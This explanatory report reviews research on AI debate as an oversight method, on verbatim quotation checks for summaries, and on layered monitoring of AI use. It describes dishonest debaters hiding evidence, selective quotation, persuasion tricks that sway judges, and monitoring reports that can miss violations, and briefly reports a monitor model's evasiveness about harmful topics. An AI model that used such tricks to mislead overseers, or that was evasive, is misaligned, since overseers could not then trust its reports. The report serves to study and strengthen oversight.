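In the earlier example, an agent found no tampering in the logs it searched, but the search would have caught only 30% of cases. A debater arguing that nobody tampered with the system can report the clean result and leave out the search's limits. The opponent has a strong incentive to mention them, which would let the judge see that the clean result is weak evidence. In a consultancy, the judge would have to think of asking how much the search covered.

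An informed opponent can also be far more efficient than spot checks. If one file in 100 contains the evidence against a claim, an overseer who opens ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. An opponent who has read all 100 can quote it straight away.

This works only if the opponent notices the omission, has room to raise it, and faces a judge who gives it weight. The chance that a missing caveat affects the decision is the product of three probabilities:

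$$P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{raised} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{given weight} \mid \text{raised})$$

If each is 80%, the caveat affects the decision only about half the time (51%).

The same incentive can also produce misleading caveats. When the first debater's claim is sound, the opponent still has to attack it and may present a trivial limitation as a serious one, which can make the judge doubt good evidence.

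### The first experiments

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that reading the arguments from short debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues had better results with longer exchanges and skilled human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found a similar advantage when models debated questions from the same collection.

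| Debaters or consultants | Judges | Accuracy with consultancy (%) | Accuracy with debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 54 | 76 |

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and model judges were right 48% of the time. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which the judge can trust the quotations, because otherwise a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

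Michael and colleagues did not find the same benefit when GPT-4 did the debating. Their judges rated it much worse than human debaters at answering an opponent's points, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

In the human sessions, the accuracy rates imply that judges chose wrongly in 25 of 96 consultancies and 24 of 154 debates. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate did better even though debaters revealed less of the story than consultants did (3.5% compared with 5.8%), so having an opponent with a reason to quote the inconvenient parts mattered more than the amount of evidence quoted.

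The 24 failed debates show where each premise can be wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. These categories overlap, and the percentages are rough because the sample is small, but both the debaters and the judges clearly could have done better.

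*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with models in every role. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the researchers assigned the answers to be argued for. But on questions about an article, every model judge did best when it read the article itself. On tasks with no hidden text, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Overseers should therefore read the source when they have time, and use debate when reading it is impractical.

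### How much the replies add

The evidence suggests that debaters' replies to each other often matter less than having a second side. We would expect the replies to matter a great deal if debate works because opponents expose each other's omissions.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tests a format called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees what the other wrote. This format closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

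A possible explanation is that two advocates selecting evidence for opposite answers will often reveal each other's omissions by accident, when one quotes a helpful passage that the other left out. A missing caveat may not come out this way, because someone has to see the claim before pointing out its limits. These experiments can't show whether that is true, because they scored whole answers and did not track individual caveats.

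Training models against a real opponent can still help judges. After Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates, judges became about four percentage points more accurate. Training models as consultants, which try to persuade a judge without an opponent, produced no such improvement, even when the judge read consultants' arguments for both answers.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a second model, the critic, saw the first model's answer and decided whether to agree with it. Neither model had to defend an assigned position. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 (here, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers) compared with open consultancy.

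| Debater and judge | Task | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the first pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Nearly all the improvement came from the opening critique, and further replies made no measurable difference.

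In the pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges checked much less once there was a critic, repeating its disagreement as if it were evidence. With only five pairs, it is a plausible hypothesis at best that these two differences explain when debate helps, but an overseer can test for both conditions beforehand on problems with known answers.

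### When the judge already has an opinion

The judges in the story experiments began with no opinion because they knew nothing about the plot. Overseers usually start with an opinion, and people tend to accept arguments that support what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19. The participants were 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were skeptical of it. They judged whether a claim was true, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then judged the claim again. The models had relevant sources and cited them.

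| Participants | Consultancy, before and after (%) | Debate, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | 63.4 → 55.9 | 64.2 → 71.1 |
| Skeptical | 59.3 → 64.3 | 62.0 → 69.0 |
| All | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |

Debate improved accuracy in both groups by about seven points. The abstract gives its benefit as "+15.2% accuracy" for people who accepted the consensus, but that figure is the gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy (71.1 and 55.9), and about half of it arose because consultancy lowered accuracy. Among skeptics, the final difference between debate and consultancy could have been due to chance.

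Consultants did the most damage when they argued for the wrong answer to a participant who began with the correct one. This happened in 140 sessions, and only 49.3% of these participants still had the correct answer at the end. Participants were overconfident after both formats, but less so after debate.

In both formats, the judge had no reason to think one answer was more likely to be right just because a model argued for it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied a more realistic case, in which people know the system is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 participants answered hard questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it freely. These arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second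 study, participants could check the model's long answers online, and some also received research guidance from the model. With or without this guidance, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

This creates a difficult standard for debate to meet, because someone who simply accepts every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $c$ the share of right answers the judge accepts, and $w$ the share of wrong answers the judge rejects. Judging beats accepting everything only when

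$$(1-a)\,w > a\,(1-c).$$

Suppose a debate leads the judge to reject 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. If the system is right 75% of the time, the judge gains 15 points of accuracy by catching wrong answers and loses about 11 by rejecting right ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, the judge gains 6 points and loses 13.5. The same debate would help with the weaker system and hurt with the better one, unless a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as it often does when an overseer is approving something dangerous or irreversible.

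Kenton and colleagues let models choose which answer to defend. When judges heard only from a consultant, a single model arguing for its chosen answer, they tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer, judges were much better at spotting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

### People and weaker models as judges

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues) compared human and model judges on little-known scientific and technical developments. The human experiments had 507 participants. The researchers balanced each group so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim for three rounds, with at most 100 words a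 turn.

People's accuracy rose significantly after they read a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the percentages imply that only about 90 people read a debate before answering about the same claim, and in a group that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. Debate moved people away from false beliefs but left many of them unable to tell which side was right.

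When the researchers combined the votes of small groups after a debate and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. An overseer with an important decision could therefore ask several colleagues to read the transcript separately and vote before they talk.

Model judges had mixed results. These are the scores when the researchers did not give them a belief to start from:

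| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The models started with much higher scores than the people, so they had less room to improve and more room to decline. For a closer comparison, Carro and colleagues wrote a true or false general belief into the models' standing instructions. GPT-4o then improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, while three other large models hardly changed. The paper's title is too broad, since debate did help some of the weaker models.

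Claude Sonnet 4's average combined two opposite changes. When its instructions contained a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after a debate, but when they contained a false one, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The arguments from both sides seem to have given the model more material to defend its initial position. It may also have been following its instructions rather than showing a bias of its own. Either way, a developer who describes a system as reliable in a judge's instructions may weaken the effect of any debate that follows.

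Rahman and colleagues had a more encouraging result for model judges. With debate, judges without a persona reached 69.8% accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, about the same as people (70.1%), and those imitating particular kinds of people reached 78.5%. The evidence supports testing the particular judge on the kind of question it will have to decide, but not a general preference for human or model judges.

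### Persuasive writing with the same evidence

The last premise is that a judge favors the better evidence rather than the better performance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories whose solutions were known. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the case, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal, for six turns in all. The researchers told both sides to stick to the facts of the story.

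They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal, using one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring** gives an early piece of information too much influence over the rest.
- **Verbosity** makes the argument longer.
- **Fallacies** include false dilemmas and hasty generalizations.
- **Jargon** makes the argument sound expert without adding substance.

The researchers applied each technique to each side of each story, in two versions. With one unaltered dialogue per story, this made 68 dialogues. Each of the 369 participants read one dialogue and chose the culprit, with a small bonus for being right.

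The techniques moved judgments towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2.9 to 14.2). The shift is half the difference between how often people chose side A when it was manipulated and when side B was:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{A manipulated}) - P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{B manipulated})\right]$$

If people would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would choose A in the first case and 41% in the second. The evidence in the story stayed the same, so the shift came from how the debaters used it. Verbosity is a partial exception because the longer version also contained one more supporting reason.

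No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimated effects were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but there were too few readers for each technique to distinguish these effects from chance. The study therefore gives overseers no basis for watching for one technique in particular.

The 8.6-point estimate is probably higher than it would be for a first attempt at the same techniques, because the researchers filtered out manipulated dialogues that had no effect on models or that backfired. Six models judged each dialogue before any person did. The researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise they generated a new version.

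How much higher is hard to tell. Some dialogues may have passed by luck. For example, if each model had a 5% chance of switching towards the manipulated side at random and a 5% chance of switching away, a useless manipulation would pass about 20% of the time:

$$0.95^6 - 0.90^6 \approx 0.20$$

Selection by models also can't create an effect on people, who were new judges, so the result is good evidence that these dialogues swayed readers. It is also a reasonable guide to what a debater could do if it tried out arguments on model judges first, as training might teach it to do, but it doesn't reliably show how often ordinary debates mislead people.

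The experiment also left out the main protection that debate offers, a live opponent who might expose misleading arguments. The researchers rewrote one side but kept the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the new fallacy or jargon. The experiment also had no consultancy group, so the results don't show whether debate is more or less vulnerable to these techniques than a one-sided report. The effect could differ considerably on other material because all the dialogues came from four stories.

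Readers who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than other readers (48% compared with 63%), but only 30% identified it. Readers who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have been more careful readers, so telling everyone to focus on physical evidence might not help as much, though it would still be sensible to test that instruction.

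Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues also report that readers were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which they interpret as an effect of speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. Across both orders, readers seem to have done little better than guessing.

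### Reading a summary of the debate

An overseer short of time may ask another model to summarize the debate. Nobody appears to have directly tested how this changes a judge's decision. The nearest experiments use summaries for other purposes. For example, *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) includes a setup in which the debating agents read a model's summary of earlier rounds.

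Judges will probably do worse with a summary of the debate than with the transcript, because the summarizer can drop a caveat that the opponent restored. If a caveat has a 51% chance of affecting a judge who reads the transcript, and a summary keeps half of such caveats, the chance falls to about 26%. The judge also can't tell that a reply is missing if the summary reads as though nobody raised the objection.

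Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, offer a way to detect this kind of loss. Their method maps which arguments support or attack each proposal in a debate, does the same for the summary, and compares the balance:

$$\text{pro-con ratio} = \frac{\text{arguments for}}{\text{arguments for} + \text{arguments against}}$$

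In a worked example, a proposal has one argument for it and three against, so 25% of the arguments support it. A summary that omits all three objections raises that share to 100% and makes an unpopular proposal look unopposed, even though every sentence in the summary could be accurate.

The count is an imperfect check. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model Cunningham and colleagues used to map the arguments, classified only 68% of test pairs correctly. A ratio also gives every objection equal weight, so a summary could keep two minor objections, drop the decisive one and still look fairly balanced.

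For debates as short as the ones in these experiments, the simplest answer is to read the transcript. Khan and colleagues limited theirs to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues used a format that allowed at most 600. An overseer who wants to read less can set a word limit before the debate starts. Each side then chooses its own strongest points, and no third model decides which objections to leave out.

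## Quoting the source word for word

The judges in the story debates had not read the story, but they could rely on the quotations because a program had checked them. The same check works for any summary if the summarizer attaches a verbatim passage from the source to each claim. An ordinary program, rather than another model, then confirms that the source contains the passage. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still leave out the next sentence, which may limit the finding.

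### One source and three summaries

Suppose an overseer has to decide whether to use a new backup tool for the company's customer database. The source is a short test report:

> We tested the new backup tool on 12 office servers. Each restore took about 40 minutes. The tool recovered every file we had deleted. None of the servers ran a database, so the tool may fail on databases.

The last sentence matters most for this decision. A summarizer could condense the report in these ways:

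| Version | Summary |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase without the limit | The new backup tool reliably recovers deleted files. |
| Quotation that stops early | In testing, the new backup tool "recovered every file we had deleted". |
| Quotation that keeps the limit | On 12 office servers, none of which ran a database, the tool "recovered every file we had deleted", but it "may fail on databases". |

An overseer who reads the paraphrase or the quotation that stops early might approve the tool for the database. The quotation is arguably more dangerous because it looks like proof.

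### How a program checks a quotation

The check has six steps:

1. The summarizer returns each claim with a quotation and the name of the source file.
2. The program normalizes the spacing in both texts, so that line breaks and double spaces don't prevent a match.
3. It searches the source for the exact string. If there is no match, it rejects the quotation.
4. It stores the position of the match in the original file. If the string occurs more than once, it asks for a longer quotation.
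5. It extends the match to the full sentence.
6. It looks for hedges in the sentences on either side and flags any that the summary lacks.

In the example, the program finds "recovered every file we had deleted" at characters 98 to 132 and extends the quote to the whole third sentence. The next sentence contains "may" but the early-stopping summary doesn't, so the program flags that summary. It doesn't flag the version that keeps the limit.

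The fifth step guards against quotations that reverse the source's meaning. For example, the words "the servers ran a database" appear word for word in the test report, but in a sentence that begins with "None of".

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, built a summarizing system around a version of the first four steps. The model returns only the quotation, and a program finds its position, because models miscount positions in text. Nobody appears to have tested the last two steps, and the hedge check has gaps. It would wrongly flag a summary that reworded the limit as "nobody has tried it on a database". It would also miss the limit if the sentence about the 40 minutes came between the finding and the limit, and in a research paper the finding and its limit can be pages apart. A flag is a good reason to look at the source, but a summary that isn't flagged may still have left out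 a limit.

Loose matching also causes trouble. Some programs ignore punctuation, and one that deletes decimal points would accept "40%" as a quotation of "4.0%". When Guan's program finds no exact match, it accepts a passage with a similarity of at least 0.85, where

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{characters inserted or deleted}}{\text{total characters in both strings}}.$$

Suppose a model copies "so the tool may fail on databases" but adds the word "not" after "may". The similarity is 1 − 4/70, or about 0.94, so the false quotation passes. If a program allows near matches, it should show the reader the source text at the stored position, not the model's copy.

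### How the debate experiments marked quotations

Michael and colleagues highlighted certified quotations in yellow. A panel beside the transcript listed the quotations in the order they appeared in the story, which helped judges see how they fit together.

Khan and colleagues had model debaters put tags around their quotations. A program looked for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labeled each quotation as verified or unverified. It did not check text in ordinary quotation marks. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues adapted these instructions and warned model judges that text in ordinary quotation marks counts as unverified.

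Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge debaters and consultants, themselves GPT-4-Turbo, that could use only arguments, only quotations, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Without quotations, the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily, and any writing in its own words helped it persuade the judge. The researchers kept both arguments and quotations because the result was more natural to read.

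This is good evidence that quotations help a judge who can't read the source. It doesn't show how much checking them helps, because no version of the test used unchecked quotations. Model judges sometimes believed quotations labeled as unverified despite the instructions, so it is safer to delete a quotation that fails the check than to label it.

Human judges relied on quotations too. Of the 16 who gave feedback partway through the project, 13 said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

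### What a match leaves open

A match shows that a quotation exists. The overseer also needs to know whether it supports the claim and whether it represents the source fairly. The backup report shows how these can come apart:

| Claim | Passage quoted | Exists? | Supports the claim? | Representative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool protects databases. | "recovered every file we had deleted" | Yes | No | No |
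| The tool recovered the deleted files. | "recovered every file we had deleted" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The tool recovered the deleted files but may fail on databases. | Both the finding and the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the "Exists?" column can be checked mechanically. A person or model has to understand the passage to judge whether it supports the claim, and has to know what else is in the source to judge whether the passage is representative.

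### How often cited sources support the claims

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results, with links to the web pages they draw on. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 by submitting trending searches. A model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. About one claim in nine (11.0%) lacked support:

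- For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the point.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In that sample, the model never marked a supported claim as unsupported. But the researchers could not collect text from social media and video sites, which some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them, so a correct forecast could look unsupported.

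Other choices lowered the reported rate. The researchers counted a claim as supported even if the pages backed it only in broader or less specific terms. For example, one overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars, but the only page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. An overseer who cares about scope would call that claim unsupported. Counting all such claims as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%.

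Citing more credible pages wouldn't necessarily fix this, since Xu and colleagues found that source quality and claim accuracy were largely independent. Requiring a quotation would probably help most with the 7.0% of claims that no cited page mentions, because the summarizer would have no relevant passage to quote. It could still quote an irrelevant one, so someone would have to read the quotations.

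Many statements have no citation to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews, could score only 12,175 of 24,060 statements against a cited source. One overview told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages included that instruction.

### When a true quotation misrepresents the source

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines two standards for a sentence $u$ that cites a set of quotations $Q$. A paraphrase must convey the same information as the quotations ($Q \Leftrightarrow u$). The looser standard, which most citation systems aim for, requires only that the sentence add nothing to the quotations ($Q \Rightarrow u$).

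The statement that the tool recovered every deleted file meets both standards if it is supported by the quotation "recovered every file we had deleted". This is because the standards compare the statement only with the chosen passage, and the limit is in a different passage. Worledge and colleagues point out that with an exact quotation, readers need to check only that it isn't out of context. That is less work, but the remaining check is the one needed to catch selective quotation.

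In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, as in the earlier ones between people, most of the human judges' mistakes (74%) involved key evidence that they could not get out of the consultant. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support them, all of which could pass the string match, and avoided the passages that would prove them wrong.

A summary made entirely of copied sentences can unintentionally mislead. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) lists several ways this happens. A copied sentence may begin with "but" when the summary has left out the point it qualifies, or contain an "it" that now seems to refer to something else. If a report covered two backup tools, "It recovered every file" could end up after a sentence about the wrong tool.

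Model judges have trouble with true statements about the wrong scope. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six fairly small models multiple-choice questions, such as what California's minimum wage was on a certain date. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without help, then added a true statement about a different year, place or entity. The models switched to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% when the researchers also supplied the statement that applied.

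When asked directly, the models correctly identified only 62.4% of the out-of-scope statements, although each one gave its scope explicitly. Instructing the models to use only applicable information roughly halved how often they switched to the wrong answer, but mainly because they declined to answer more often. The instruction also lowered their accuracy when the right statement was present.

So asking for the missing passage seems better than warning the judge about selective quotation. In the backup example, the overseer could tell the summarizer to quote anything in the test report about databases, or to state that it found nothing. But the overseer must know which limit matters. *MisleadQA* also tested only single facts with clear answers, so its results are only a rough guide to long reports.

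A model judge also needs a verdict for selective claims. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) could label a claim "conflicting" if it was literally true but left out context that would change the impression it gave. They used the label less often than they should have, so a developer who adds one like it still has to test whether the judge uses it.

### Choosing the passages before writing

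A summarizer that writes first and looks for quotations afterwards may find a passage that fits a sentence it has already overstated. The alternative is to choose the passages first and write only from those. Guan's system does this for groups of news articles:

1. A model splits each article into short claims and copies a supporting quotation for each.
2. A program locates the quotations and drops any claim whose quotation it can't find.
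3. Models group claims that mean the same thing and mark those that contradict each other.
4. The system selects the most important groups, and a model writes the summary from them, ending each sentence with the labels of the groups it used.
5. Another model checks each sentence against the passages behind its labels. The system tries to repair a sentence that fails, then drops it if the repair doesn't work.

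This guarantees that every sentence leads to a real passage, but the passage may not support the sentence. A model can misread a passage, group claims that differ slightly, or make a mistake in the final check.

Guan compared the system with Attribute First, an earlier method that also selects passages before writing, and with a model that cited whole passages in the usual way. Three people judged 255 claims from each:

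| Method | Claims fully supported (%) | Average time to check a claim (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Guan's system | 89 | 9 |
| Attribute First | 82 | 14 |
| Ordinary summary with cited passages | 68 | 31 |

The times cover only checking whether the cited text supports the claim. People saw the claim and the cited text but could not open the rest of the article. Checking whether a quotation is representative of the article would take longer.

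Choosing the passages before writing mainly guarantees that readers have a passage to check each sentence against, and was not the main reason for the improvement. When Guan kept the rest of the system but added citations after writing, an automatic evaluator rated 79% of the citations as correct, compared with 84% for the full system. The bigger difference was that 11% of the sentences then had no good citation.

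Grouping claims before writing did help the system report disagreements between sources. In 245 news stories, it reported 61% of the conflicts and attributed each side to an article that took it. Attribute First reported 22%. The ordinary summaries reported 18% and usually gave a single agreed version instead, so their readers would rarely have learned of the disagreement.

Evidence from two 2025 papers also favors selecting passages first, though the gains vary. In *GenerationPrograms*, extracting passages before a model answered a question raised the citation score (F1) by 3.8 and 2.9 points on two sets of questions, compared with not condensing the sources. In *LLMQuoter*, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when given the full text and 88.5% when given the right quotations. A very small Llama model improved from 24.4% to 62.2%. The *LLMQuoter* results are best cases, because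 the models received quotations already known to be the right ones and skipped the hard part of the task, which is choosing them.

### What quotation costs

The most visible drawback of quoting is length. The backup report has 38 words, and the version that quotes the finding and keeps the limit has 24, so it is barely a summary. A shorter option is "The tool recovered every deleted file on 12 servers, but nobody tested it on a database", with the quotations behind a link. The limit should stay in the sentence, since many readers won't open the link. In the earlier test of probability phrases, putting numbers behind a link did little to improve readers' understanding.

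Quotations also make an answer less convenient. Worledge and colleagues had people rate systems that ranged from listing excerpts to rewriting sources freely. As the rewriting became freer, ratings of usefulness rose by as much as 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to half, and people took up to three times as long to check the citations. These tests used GPT-4, so newer models may write smoother answers around quotations, but the trade-off probably remains. Quotations are most worthwhile for the few claims that could change a decision.

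Guan's system also costs about eight times as much to run as ordinary summarization and takes 65 seconds longer. It saves a person 22 seconds on each claim they check, so it saves time overall once they check three claims. If nobody checks any, the extra computation is much less useful.

Quotation marks may also create trust that the evidence doesn't deserve. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and trusted answers less when they checked the citations. The experiment didn't test quotations, but an exact quotation seems likely to increase trust at least as much. Marking a quotation "found in source" would be more accurate than marking it "verified", which readers could take to mean that the claim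 is true.

Finally, some evidence is too scattered to quote. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. When a fact had support in several news articles, even Guan's system, which was designed for this task, found only 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for Attribute First.

A statement that something is missing has no passage to quote. If an agent reports that none of 300 files contains a password, the evidence is the list of files it searched and the search it ran. If every claim must have a quotation, a summarizer could leave out such statements, including "nobody tested databases". The summarizer should be able to attach a count or a search record instead of a quotation.

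Models also sometimes copy text incorrectly. In Guan's system, the program could match about 97% of quotations from Claude Opus 4.8 to the source text, and roughly 90% from the older Llama 3.1 70B. Dropping claims with unmatched quotations keeps the summary accurate, but one of those claims could state an important limit on the evidence, so the program should list what it dropped.

### Whether hedges survive better in quotations

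No study appears to have measured whether requiring a summarizer to quote its source preserves more hedges. Du and colleagues tested an instruction to keep hedges, but not a requirement to quote.

The closest test looked at notes that agents store for later use. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) compared two products that rewrite conversations into short facts with a store that keeps each message word for word. In ten constructed cases, a user tentatively said that a colleague had become an administrator, which was false. Both products recorded the remark as fact every time, while the verbatim store never did.

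Agents then used the stored notes, each labeled "unverified", to decide whether to grant Alice access. They wrongly granted 38% and 37% of requests with the two products and 17% with the verbatim store. Keeping the hedge helped most models, but Qwen 2.5 72B still granted 72% of requests when it had the original wording, which accounts for most of the 17%. The other four models granted between 0% and 6%.

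The verbatim store kept whole messages, so it could not cut off a hedge. Selecting passages is riskier because it can leave out the sentence that contains a hedge, even if every selected sentence is quoted exactly. When Wake and colleagues retrieved passages from their health videos instead of summarizing them, hedges still became significantly less common overall. Conversational hedges, some of which were probably filler, became less common, while the rate of formal hedges did not change significantly.

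A fairly simple direct test would be to have the same model summarize the same documents within the same word limit, with and without required quotations. Researchers could then score each claim's certainty as Du and colleagues did. They would need to score the quotations and the surrounding prose separately, because a summarizer could quote "may fail on databases" and still introduce it with "The tool is ready to use".

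## Building monitoring reports that an overseer can check

A checked quotation helps someone reading a summary of one document. But an overseer may also be responsible for thousands of trajectories that no person will open. In that case, a second model or a program reads them and writes a monitoring report. The overseer sees only what this monitor includes, and if it misses something, the mistake may not show up later as a broken feature.

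### Summarizing in layers

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Checking its activity one interaction at a time would have missed some kinds of misuse. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing software or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and often only the pattern across many requests shows which. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how the company dealt with this:

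1. A model condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. It sorts possible harms into tiers and cites representative interactions.
3. Staff use the tiers to choose which reports to review, and they can open the cited interactions to check the model's conclusions.

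The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not listed that kind of harm.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-layer summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, including some summaries with minor faults. At this rate, a usage report on 200 interactions would draw on about eight summaries that were not accurate enough, though many of the errors might not affect the report's conclusions.

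The second layer has no such figure. Sumers and colleagues call the usage reports highly reliable, but their review process was much better at catching false alarms than missed violations. Staff read the usage report first and opened the cited interactions, along with a random sample of others, only if the report suggested a violation. A wrongly reassuring report, like the mistaken "no tampering" summary, gave them no reason to look further. Opening a few interactions behind some of the reassuring reports would help to measure how often such reports are wrong.

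Anthropic tested another layered system more thoroughly. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that summarizes conversations from many users, groups similar ones, gives each group a title, and sorts the groups under broader headings. People checked each layer on both ordinary conversations and ones that safety software had flagged. The researchers also ran the whole system on about 39,000 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew.

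| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 93 | 98 |
| Group titles | 99 | 96 |
| Broader headings | 95 | 99 |
| The three multiplied | 87 | 93 |
| Whole system, synthetic data | 94 | 84 |

Multiplying the layers' scores would have underestimated the system's performance on ordinary conversations and overestimated it on concerning ones. The system may have done better than the product on ordinary conversations because a flawed summary can still put a conversation in the right group. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the worse result on concerning conversations partly to the model's evasiveness about harmful topics, and partly to poorer test data and overlapping categories. Anyone who builds a layered report should therefore test the complete system as well as its parts, especially on the cases that matter most.

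Even the complete test measured only whether a conversation ended up under the right heading, so a summary could drop every hedge and still pass. The most common fault in the conversation summaries was leaving out some of the topics when a long conversation covered several. Among flagged conversations, the usual fault in a group's title was describing the harm too generally, which widens the scope of the claim.

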